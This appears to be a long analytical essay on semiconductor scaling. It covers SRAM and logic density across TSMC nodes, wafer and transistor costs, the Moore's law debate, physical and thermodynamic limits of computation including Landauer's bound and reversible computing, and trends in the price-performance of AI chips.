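SRAM barely shrank in TSMC's 3-nanometre generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* gives an SRAM cell area of 0.0199 square micrometres for the original N3 process, only 5% smaller than N5's 0.021. The cheaper and more widely used N3E went back to the N5 cell, so its SRAM did not shrink.

Chips shrink less overall because their memory shrinks slowly. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Process Technology*, written before N3 went into production, assumed as a rule of thumb that a modern chip is 70% SRAM and 30% logic, and expected a design to shrink by about 26% at most from N5 to N3. That estimate assumed much better memory scaling than TSMC achieved. N3's SRAM cells are only 5% smaller than N5's, so the new chip's area is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 ÷ 1.6 = 0.85 of the old one, a shrink of 15%. With N3E the shrink is 11%, even though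 logic density rose by 60%.

TSMC bases its density figure for whole chips on a mix of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. For that mix, density rises by 15% from N3E to N2 and by 20% from N2 to A14. If only the logic shrank from N5 to N3E, density rose by 23% in that step. Together, the three steps increase density by a factor of 1.7 in eight years, a rate of one doubling in about ten years.

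SRAM has recently started to shrink again. TSMC's N2 reached 38 megabits per square millimetre, and Intel has given the same figure for its 18A process. TSMC's figure for A14 is 48, which is 1.28 times the density of N2P and a larger increase than the one for logic. If A14 arrives on time, SRAM density will have grown 1.5-fold since N5, a doubling time of almost fourteen years. The step from N2P to A14 alone implies a doubling time of about seven years. One node is weak evidence for a new trend, but it contradicts the view, common after N3, that SRAM would not shrink any further.

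If logic improves by a factor of 1.23, SRAM by 1.28 and the whole chip by 1.2, analogue circuits in TSMC's mix can improve by only about 4%.

### How engineers still raise density

Chipmakers used to raise density mainly by printing everything smaller. They now get much of the gain by changing the shape of the transistor and the position of the wiring.

N2 is TSMC's first node with gate-all-around transistors. In the previous design, the FinFET, current flows through an upright fin of silicon with the gate on three sides. In the new design, according to TechSpot, the gate surrounds a stack of thin horizontal sheets that carry the current. Having the gate on every side reduces leakage, which allows a shorter transistor or a slightly lower voltage. Stacking the sheets also provides more current from the same area of silicon.

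Manufacturers can also make chips denser by moving the power wires. A conventional chip has all its wiring on top of the transistors, where the thick wires that supply power take up space needed for the thin ones that carry signals. With backside power delivery, manufacturers thin the wafer from behind and run the power wires underneath, so circuits can sit closer together without any feature becoming smaller. Thicker, shorter power wires also lose less voltage. Intel introduced the technique in 18A as PowerVia, and TSMC will introduce it in A16 as Super Power Rail. A16 is essentially N2P with this change, so its 7 to 10% gain in density is a fair estimate of the technique's benefit. Backside power delivery requires extra design work and processing, and is worthwhile mainly for large chips that draw a lot of power. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer for A16.

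A larger gain could come from stacking the transistors themselves. Logic circuits pair a transistor that conducts when the gate voltage is high with one that conducts when it is low, and the two normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, places one on top of the other, which nearly halves the area of the pair. Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops processes with the major chipmakers, projected CFETs for around 2032 in its 2022 roadmap. In June 2026 IBM showed a prototype of what it calls a nanostack architecture, which doubles transistor density, equivalent to two years of progress at the old rate. Further gains would require more layers, and each layer adds manufacturing steps, so density could keep rising this way without transistors becoming cheaper.

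Lithography still sets the smallest spacing that a single exposure can print. Half of that spacing, the half-pitch, follows the formula

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ reflects the quality of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Manufacturers used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres for many years, but extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nanometres. At a k₁ of 0.32 and the standard aperture of 0.33, EUV prints a half-pitch of 13 nanometres. ASML's newer High-NA machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to 8 nanometres and would allow 2.8 times as many features in the same area.

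Manufacturers can also get below 13 nanometres with the older machines by exposing a layer twice, placing the second pattern between the lines of the first, so the choice of machine is largely about cost. A High-NA machine sells for about $380 million, roughly twice the price of a standard EUV machine. It also exposes only half the area at a time, so a chip as large as Nvidia's would need two exposures stitched together.

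TSMC announced in April 2026 that none of its nodes through 2029 would use High-NA. Zhang explained that the company's researchers keep finding ways to shrink circuits with existing machines, and that High-NA is "very, very expensive". Intel plans to use it from 2027 or 2028 for its 14A process. If TSMC is right, its customers will get slightly denser chips at a lower price than High-NA would allow. TSMC could also still adopt High-NA later, which counts against the idea that lithography has reached its limit.

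The industry has pushed back its shared forecast for finer wiring, though. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems used to place a half-pitch of 8 nanometres in 2028 and now places it in 2033. According to the roadmap, better circuit layouts and packaging have made finer wiring less urgent. But we would also expect a delay if finer wiring had become too difficult or expensive, and we cannot distinguish between these explanations from the roadmap alone.

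### Whether transistors still get cheaper

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working chips:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (wafer area × density × yield)

Finished silicon used to cost about the same per unit of area at every node, but wafers have become much more expensive. At constant yield, a new node lowers the cost per transistor only if density rises by a larger factor than wafer price.

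TSMC does not publish wafer prices, so outsiders have to estimate them, and their conclusions about when transistors stopped getting cheaper differ by more than a decade. One common claim is that this happened at the 28-nanometre node, which TSMC introduced in 2011. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, estimated at a 2023 conference that the cost of 100 million logic gates had stayed about flat since that node.

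Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reached a different result in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020). They used TSMC's financial data to estimate its wafer price at each node, then calculated the price of a chip with 90.7 billion transistors. The silicon for that chip would have cost an estimated $2,433 at 90 nanometres, which dates from 2004, $453 at 28 nanometres and $233 at 7 nanometres. The estimated price fell by 21% a year until 28 nanometres and by 9% a year from there to 7 nanometres. The decline ended around 2020, with a slight rise to $238 at 5 nanometres.

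The newest nodes may have reversed the decline in cost per transistor. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, industry analyst Ben Bajarin (2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and will cost about $11 on A16. He based the estimate on wafer prices, the yield of large chips and the density they achieve in practice. His range for A16 runs from the high single digits to the low teens, and he is more confident in the direction of the change than in the exact cost. By his account, cost per transistor was already almost flat through N3E and begins to rise clearly with N2.

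His figures for factories allow a partial check. The equipment and buildings to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16, an increase of 75 to 88%. Over the same nodes, density rises by roughly 50% for TSMC's mix of circuits and by about 110% for logic alone. Factory investment per transistor therefore ends up between about a sixth lower and a quarter higher. If the total cost per transistor doubles, most of the increase has to come from other inputs, such as lower yields, more processing steps and higher prices per wafer.

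Some of those inputs may be temporary. Yields improve as engineers gain experience with a process, so comparing an established N5 with a new A16 would exaggerate the increase. Wafer prices also include TSMC's profit, and AI companies are currently competing for everything it can make. The Chinese report on the Munich event says wafer prices are expected to rise by up to 20% in 2027. That rise would make transistors on existing nodes more expensive without any change in the technology, and part of it could disappear if demand weakened.

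The estimates also differ on how much a transistor costs. For the same 5-nanometre generation, Khan and Mann's hypothetical chip works out at $2.60 per billion transistors, half of Bajarin's figure. Much of the difference probably comes from density. Their chip has 149 million transistors per square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100, made with a version of that process, has 98 million.

Prices for N2 are just as uncertain. Press reports put the price of an N2 wafer 10% to more than 50% above that of an N3 wafer. Since density rises by 15 to 20%, a transistor on N2 could cost 8% less than on N3 or over 30% more. Together, the estimates support the claim that transistors stopped getting much cheaper around 2020. The evidence that they are becoming more expensive to make is weaker and depends heavily on one analyst's model.

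### The argument over whether Moore's law is dead

G. Dan Hutcheson, a TechInsights analyst who had championed Moore's law for more than forty years, declared it dead in October 2025. He sees the law as having always been about economics, because lower prices created new demand. *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025) argues that it ended because wafer cost per unit of area now rises faster than transistor density. Hutcheson expects progress to continue through new materials and designs that make chips more valuable instead of cheaper.

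Moore's original argument supports this reading better than the popular version of the law does, because it was about the chip on which each component costs least. If transistors cost more on A16 than on N5, a buyer who wants the cheapest transistors should stay with N5, and the most economical chip stops gaining transistors even though denser chips are available. Moore's law in this strict sense can end while density is still rising, and it has ended if Bajarin's figures are right.

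Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the same economic point since at least 2022, when he responded to complaints about the price of new graphics cards by saying that Moore's law was dead and that chips would no longer get cheaper. The trend in wafer prices supports his claim, but he was also defending Nvidia's high prices. The company's sales pitch depends on the idea that customers can no longer wait for ordinary processors to improve and should buy specialised ones.

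Intel has the opposite interest, since it sells manufacturing processes. Pat Gelsinger, its chief executive until 2024, insisted in 2022 that Moore's law was alive. He set a target of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030, up from about 100 billion, which would mean doubling the count every 2.4 years. By the end of 2023 he was saying that doubling actually took closer to three years. Intel counts every transistor in the package, which may contain dozens of separate pieces of silicon. This is a reasonable measure of what engineers can build, but not of cost, because a package with twice as much silicon can have twice as many transistors without any of them being smaller or cheaper.

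TSMC once published a defence of Moore's law based on transistor density. In a 2024 interview, TSMC's Zhang said he did not care whether the law was alive or dead, as long as the company could keep improving its technology. TSMC's customers choose chips based on performance, energy use and price, which can improve at different rates.

AI forecasters can take much the same attitude, because their models use a rate of improvement in price-performance, not Moore's law itself. The company's figures give a rough idea of how much manufacturing still contributes to that rate. From N5 to A14, transistors become 45 to 59% faster at the same power. If the cost per transistor and the chip's design stay the same, price-performance rises by the same amount, or about 5 to 6% a year. Epoch AI has measured a rate of 49% a year for AI chips since 2023.

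## The physical limits of silicon transistors and of computation

Transistors now shrink slowly, and how long they can keep improving depends partly on how much room physics leaves. People who predict "the end" of progress in computing often have different limits in mind:

- A silicon transistor stops working reliably once its parts are only a few atoms across.
- Processors of the present kind, which turn nearly all their switching energy into heat, can probably become a few hundred times more energy-efficient.
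- Any computer must release some heat for every bit of information it erases. Today's AI chips release very roughly a million times this minimum, and a computer that erased nothing could go below it.

Confusing these limits leads to wrong conclusions. Engineers can build a better processor without smaller transistors, and if that kind of processor stops improving, another kind may still improve.

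### Why transistors cannot shrink forever

In quantum mechanics, an electron behaves like a wave that extends a little way into any barrier it meets, so it can tunnel through a thin one. The chance of crossing rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. Silicon dioxide is the traditional insulator between a transistor's gate and the channel that carries the current, and thinning it by 0.2 nanometres (about the width of an atom) raises the leakage through it roughly tenfold. Electrons can also tunnel along the channel when the transistor is off and the gate is very short.

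Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* lists several estimates of how small the parts of a transistor can be. A 2000 paper put the thinnest practical insulator at 1.3 nanometres, with 0.7 for the barrier itself and 0.6 to allow for rough surfaces. A 2010 paper put the shortest workable gate at about 3 nanometres. The spacing of silicon's crystal structure, about 0.5 nanometres, sets an absolute minimum size for any silicon part.

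Chipmakers came close to the insulator limit in the 2000s. They avoided it by changing the insulator's material, which let the gate control the channel through a thicker layer, and later by changing the transistor's shape. These changes greatly reduced leakage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that the 80 billion transistors of an Nvidia H100 would leak 520 watts in total if each leaked as much as an older flat transistor, but only about 0.01 watts if each leaked as much as a good FinFET. Industry forecasts from the early 2000s had expected leakage to consume most of a processor's power by the end of that decade.

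Today's transistors are also much larger than the limits set by tunnelling. An H100 has one transistor per 10,000 square nanometres, so its transistors are about 100 nanometres apart. Ho and colleagues estimate that the narrowest possible transistor would be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide. Even at 15 nanometres, a chip could hold 44 times as many transistors in the same area, if engineers could wire, power and cool them.

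Variation between transistors causes problems earlier. Impurity atoms control how silicon conducts, and a moderately doped region typically has one for every 50,000 silicon atoms. A cube of silicon 10 nanometres across contains about 50,000 atoms, so on average it holds one impurity. By chance, 37% of such cubes hold none and 26% hold two or more, so the transistors built from them behave differently. Designers now leave the channel almost free of impurities, but a few missing atoms in the insulator or a rough edge still affect how a transistor behaves. Designers therefore have to choose a voltage high enough for even the worst transistors to work, which wastes energy in the others.

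Heat is the other obstacle. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) cited a projection that designers would soon have to keep 99% of a chip switched off to stop it overheating. Better cooling has postponed this problem. An H100 draws 700 watts from 814 square millimetres of silicon, more than five times the air-cooling limit of 2011. But cooling matters more once engineers stack transistors, because heat leaves through the surface. Ten layers that each produced as much heat as an H100 would push ten times as much heat through the same area, so tall stacks need transistors that use far less power.

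### How sharply a transistor can switch

The rule that stopped voltages from falling around 2005 also limits every future transistor of the conventional type. The number of electrons with enough thermal energy to cross its barrier falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time the barrier rises by the thermal voltage, kT/q. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, T is the temperature in kelvins, and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts. A tenfold reduction therefore takes

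26 millivolts × ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts.

The gate can raise the barrier by at most one millivolt for each millivolt applied to it, so a tenfold change in current takes at least 60 millivolts at room temperature. At 100°C, the minimum rises to 74 millivolts. The transistors of 2011 needed about 100 millivolts. FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors get closer to the minimum, but no shape can go below it.

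For a transistor to leak 100,000 times less when off than it conducts at its threshold, the threshold voltage must be at least 300 millivolts, or 60 millivolts for each tenfold reduction. The supply voltage has to be higher still for the transistor to switch quickly. In theory, logic can work at a supply of only 36 millivolts. But at that voltage a transistor conducts only 10^(36/60), or about four, times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings. Studies of real circuits put the most efficient voltage at about 0.2 volts, because circuits run more slowly at lower voltages and so leak for longer during each operation. Another estimate is that practical chips need 0.5 volts, 0.2 to control leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current.

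Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Switching energy is proportional to voltage squared, so running at 0.5 volts would halve it and running at 0.2 volts would cut it twelvefold. Tunnelling transistors could avoid the 60-millivolt rule, because their gate controls how many electrons tunnel through a barrier instead of how many climb over it. So far they have carried too little current to replace ordinary transistors in fast processors.

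### A model of the GPU plateau

Epoch AI estimated how fast graphics chips (GPUs) could become if transistors stopped shrinking. Its researchers fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features, the number of cores and the process size in nanometres, explained 95% of the variation in speed:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores multiplies a chip's speed by 1.9, and halving the process size with the same number of cores multiplies it by 1.3. Speed is measured on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without the special matrix units that do most AI calculations.

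The model then extends both trends until they hit limits. Process size halves every 4.8 years until it reaches a minimum. The researchers drew this minimum at random from a distribution centred on 1.5 nanometres, with most of its weight between 0.7 and 3. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors for each, until a core has about as few as any GPU core in the data, roughly 600,000 to a few million. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and speed stops rising in 2033. Overall, Epoch AI forecast a plateau beginning between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

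Chips have already reached the bottom of that range. Nvidia gives the 32-bit speed of its last three generations as 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for Hopper, the H100's generation, 8 × 10¹³ for Blackwell and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for Rubin. Speed rose 1.9-fold from 2022 to 2026, whereas it would have risen 2.8-fold at the rate Epoch AI had found for the fastest GPUs. Rubin contains two large pieces of silicon and Hopper only one, so 32-bit speed per piece has not risen.

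This apparent early plateau mostly reflects what Nvidia chose to build. AI developers rarely need 32-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia has used the extra transistors for lower-precision matrix units. One Rubin chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic, four times the top of the plateau range. In November 2026, Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a version for scientific simulation. *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) reports that it has more than 50,000 cores and three times Blackwell's performance. If it has as many transistors as the standard Rubin, it has nearly 7 million per core, so designers could fit several times more cores before reaching the lowest transistor-per-core ratios in Epoch AI's data.

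The model's use of process size is a more serious weakness, because node names no longer correspond to physical dimensions. IBM's prototype of June 2026 uses a "sub-1-nanometre" process, which, taken literally, is smaller than more than 90% of the minimum sizes in Epoch AI's distribution. But Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that the prototype is nearly twice as dense as IBM's 2-nanometre chip. Halving every length would have made it four times as dense. IBM achieved the gain by stacking transistors, which the model leaves out. The model also has no separate limit for heat, and it assumes that process size keeps shrinking at its old pace and that AI programs can use any number of cores.

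The predicted height of the plateau depends heavily on extrapolation. Epoch AI predicts that the speed of the typical GPU will level off between 2032 and 2044 at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is later and higher than for the fastest GPUs. A typical chip cannot have a higher physical limit than the best one. The forecasts differ because typical GPUs had been improving faster, and Epoch AI considers the forecast for the fastest GPUs more reliable.

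Epoch AI also gives the plateau as 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming three years of use. However, a chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² FLOP in three years, so these figures are the output of a whole chip. For a chip that costs $10,000, the plateau would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

### The energy limit of conventional chips

Energy efficiency measures the remaining room for improvement better than node names do. Ho and colleagues estimated the highest possible energy efficiency of processors built with CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the technology used in almost all modern chips. CMOS circuits store information as electric charge and lose that charge's energy as heat each time they switch.

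The method is to add up the energy that one 4-bit operation must use:

energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

The researchers chose a range for the best value that each quantity could ever reach.

| Quantity | Today | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to switch a transistor | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | – | 30 to 3,000 |
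| Length of wire per switch | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Capacitance of wire per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The range for the number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers using about 300 transistors. Perhaps a tenth of them switch at a time, which gives the lower figure of 30. The upper figure assumes that all of them switch and that the control circuits need ten times as many again. At the middle of every range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Wires account for this much of the energy because their capacitance per metre has hardly changed in fifteen years.

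Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges many times. The results centre on 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

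The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The remaining improvement is 41-fold to about 1,000-fold within one standard deviation, and 8-fold to 5,200-fold within two. The ranges are judgements, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The estimate may be optimistic for whole computers, because the only wires it includes are those within the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80, while a 16-bit operation takes only about 0.15. Processors use each number many times to reduce the fetching energy per operation, but a system cannot become 200 times more efficient unless moving data also takes much less energy. On the other hand, the estimate excludes analogue circuits, optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory, any of which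 might do better.

Newer hardware has closed little of the gap to these limits. Nvidia states that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit or 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. That is 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, 180 times below the limit, or 1.4 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, 340 times below the limit. These figures include the power for cooling, networks and other processors, so the Rubin chip itself is closer to the limits.

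### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy requirement that applies to every kind of computer. It follows from two facts. First, the laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so information about the past cannot vanish. Second, entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, never falls overall.

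1. A memory cell holds a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it has W = 2 possible states. Its entropy is k ln W = k ln 2.
2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. It now has one possible state and an entropy of k ln 1 = 0.
3. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat of at least T × k ln 2.

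At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

To compare a chip with this bound, we have to decide how many bits one operation erases. In the Rubin data centre, a 4-bit operation uses 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

| Bits erased per 4-bit operation | Minimum energy | How far the data centre is above it |
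|---|---|---|
| 4 (two 4-bit inputs become one 4-bit result) | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 6 million times |
| 30 (one per switch, fewest switches) | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 830,000 times |
| 3,000 (one per switch, most switches) | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 8,300 times |

The middle row is the fairest comparison for an efficient conventional circuit, which discards a bit at nearly every switch. It also agrees with *Media Monitor* (2026), which reports that an MIT Technology Review article puts today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum.

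A conventional chip could not operate at Landauer's minimum, because thermal noise would make its bits unreliable. Noise flips a bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the energy barrier that protects it. If E is kT ln 2, Landauer's minimum, the probability is one half. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, and if each has two billion chances a second to fail, limiting the chip to one error a year requires a barrier of about 65 kT. That is 94 times Landauer's minimum and within the range that Ho and colleagues chose for the energy of a switch.

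Cooling the computer does not reduce the minimum total energy either. At 4 kelvins, the minimum energy per bit is 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvins to 300, so the total equals the room-temperature minimum. Real refrigerators need several times more work. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269°C (about 4 kelvins) and switches with about five times the minimum energy. Its estimated millionfold advantage over today's chips shrinks considerably once the refrigerator's power is included.

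### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy. An ordinary adder that turns 3 and 5 into 8 erases information, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. Works in Progress' *computers of the future* explains the alternative physicist Charles Bennett proposed in 1973. The computer keeps enough information to work backwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation in reverse. This returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything and recovers the energy it used.

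Reversible circuits can compute anything that ordinary ones can. One building block, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both are 1. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs, so it loses no information. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs.

Logic that loses no information still wastes energy if its circuits switch abruptly. Abruptly charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V loses ½CV² as heat, whatever the wire's resistance. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually over a time t, which loses only about CV² × RC/t, where R is the resistance. Cutting the loss tenfold requires t = 20RC, several times slower than a normal circuit, and the loss approaches zero only as t grows without limit.

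So far the energy savings have been small compared with the gap to Landauer's bound. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites a tenfold reduction in energy in simulations and a fivefold reduction in measurements, both on old manufacturing processes. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), researchers at MIT have built complete adiabatic processors, and a commercial processor from 2012 used 24% less energy by recycling the energy of its clock signal. Reversing every calculation also roughly doubles the number of steps, and storing the intermediate results takes extra memory.

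The economic obstacles to reversible computing are greater than the physical ones. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If a reversible version cost the same but ran at a tenth of the speed, a buyer would need ten to match one H100, spending an extra $270,000 to save at most $3,000. Buying reversible chips would make financial sense only if chips became much cheaper relative to electricity, or if buyers could not get more power at any price.

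This may explain why the field has attracted so little money. In MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), DeBenedictis, a supercomputing engineer, said he knew of no one with funding for reversible computing research. He argued that a convincing demonstration would make any end to efficiency gains a matter of choice. He is right about the physics, but a demonstration would not by itself make slow chips worth buying.

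### The outermost bounds

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer limited only by the laws of physics. Quantum mechanics requires a system with energy E to take at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so the system can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. Lloyd counted the computer's entire mass as energy, using E = mc², which gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The computer's memory would hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

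Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Correcting its errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a computer made of ordinary matter, with a bit stored on every atomic nucleus, could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second, compared with 3.5 × 10¹⁶ for a Rubin chip. Markov notes that Moore's law could continue for 150 years under Lloyd's bounds and for 600 under another physicist's, and calls these bounds too loose to constrain practical computers.

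Markov considers a bound based on signal speed much tighter. In t steps, a signal can reach about t processors in each direction, so about t² processors on a flat chip can contribute to one result. Each can perform t steps, which makes t³ in total. A calculation with 10¹² steps therefore takes at least as long as about 10⁴ consecutive steps, however many processors the chip has. In three dimensions, the total is t⁴ and the minimum falls to about 10³. Stacking layers of processors can make some calculations much faster, but the full benefit requires an unlimited number of layers, and chips with two or three gain little in this respect.

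### What a limit can and cannot forecast

How soon a trend reaches a physical limit depends on how fast it rises. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of GPU energy efficiency every 2.7 years. By TSMC's figures, better transistors alone will double it about every 5.6 years between N5 and A14. The table shows how long conventional chips would take to reach each limit at these rates, counting from the H100 in 2022, or from Rubin in 2026 for Landauer's bound.

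| Limit | Improvement left | Doubling every 2.7 years | Doubling every 5.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, one standard deviation below the central estimate | 41-fold | 14 years | 30 years |
| CMOS, central estimate | 207-fold | 21 years | 43 years |
| CMOS, one standard deviation above | 1,000-fold | 27 years | 56 years |
| Landauer's bound, 30 erasures per operation | 830,000-fold | 53 years | 110 years |

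The central estimate gives 2043 or 2065, but neither date is a forecast, because progress usually slows before it reaches a limit. Li and Vitányi's *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* made the same kind of extrapolation in the 1990s. It observed that the energy per operation had fallen tenfold every five years since 1940 and would have to drop below kT within 20 years if the trend continued. The physics was sound, but chips still use far more than kT per operation, because efficiency improved more slowly after Dennard scaling ended.

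Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of treating a limit on one method as a limit on all of them. Markov gives the example of diffraction, which suggested that lithography using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers used that light for several further generations by distorting the patterns on their plates to cancel the blur and by exposing each layer more than once. Tunnelling through silicon dioxide was also a limit until chipmakers stopped using silicon dioxide alone.

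Costs can also end a trend long before physics does. Transistors stopped getting much cheaper around 2020, when chips were still at least 200 times less efficient than CMOS seems to allow. Evidence on prices and manufacturing is therefore more useful than these physical limits for a forecast of the next ten years.

Physical limits are most useful for checking assumptions about the distant future. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules of electricity, enough for about 10²² 16-bit operations at the central CMOS limit, even if the chips are free. Cotra's forecast assumed that computing would eventually level off at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, a hundred times more. With 4-bit arithmetic throughout, the gap narrows to a factor of six, which is close to the margin of error. Otherwise, reaching her ceiling would take much cheaper electricity or a kind of computer that nobody yet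 manufactures at scale.

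## How AI chips improved faster than their transistors

Better transistors alone would raise the price-performance of AI chips by about 5 to 6% a year, but Epoch AI measured growth of 49% a year. Most of the gap comes from chip design. Nvidia and its rivals rebuilt graphics chips around matrix multiplication (multiplying grids of numbers), the main calculation in neural networks, and made them work with numbers that have fewer and fewer digits. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as performance.

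### The slowdown of 2017

Grace (2017) checked whether computing was still getting cheaper as fast as AI forecasts assumed. For about 25 years, computing speed per dollar had risen tenfold every four years, or 78% a year. The investigation behind her post, AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), found that it had recently been rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26% a year.

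The investigation used two datasets on graphics chips, which by then offered much cheaper computation than other processors. One combined launch prices with peak speeds in 32-bit arithmetic. The other came from archived pages of Passmark, a website that publishes its own speed test results alongside current prices. In the Passmark data, the performance per dollar of the best-value chips doubled every 3.7 years, a tenfold gain in 12 years.

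Grace called the data "a real mess". AI Impacts warned that its researchers had looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, which biases the surviving results towards what they expected. But the researchers knew the older, faster trend well, so this bias probably didn't create the slowdown.

For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the slower rate has continued. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti of 2017 cost $699 and reached 1.13 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. After inflation, the RTX 5080 of 2025 offered 4.5 times as much speed per dollar, which is again a rate of tenfold every 12 years. However, this measure leaves out the separate units for matrix arithmetic, which Nvidia began selling in its chips in the year of Grace's post. AI developers now do most of their computation on those units.

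### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 chips, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the Blackwell Ultra B300 of 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each quantity, once for all the chips and once for the fastest chip of each year. For chips with matrix units, they used the speed of those units. The table gives growth per year, and the two entries marked "about" come from dividing one trend by another.

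| Quantity | All 102 chips | Doubling time | Fastest chip each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 years | 69% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.7 years | 58% |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 30% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | 23% |
| Power | 5% | 15 years | 9% |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years | about 38% |
| 16-bit speed per watt | about 55% | 1.6 years | 55% |

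For the fastest chips, prices grew about 40% as much as speed on a logarithmic scale. Energy efficiency improved faster than price-performance because power use rose more slowly than price.

The study doesn't adjust prices for inflation, which averaged about 2.5% a year over the period. Adjusting for it raises the annual growth of 16-bit speed per dollar from 41% to about 44%. A larger problem is that neither speed trend keeps precision constant. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware until 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones. The 16-bit trend therefore includes the gain from switching to shorter numbers. Since 2020, the "32-bit" speeds have been for calculations in a format called TF32, which uses only 19 bits of each number.

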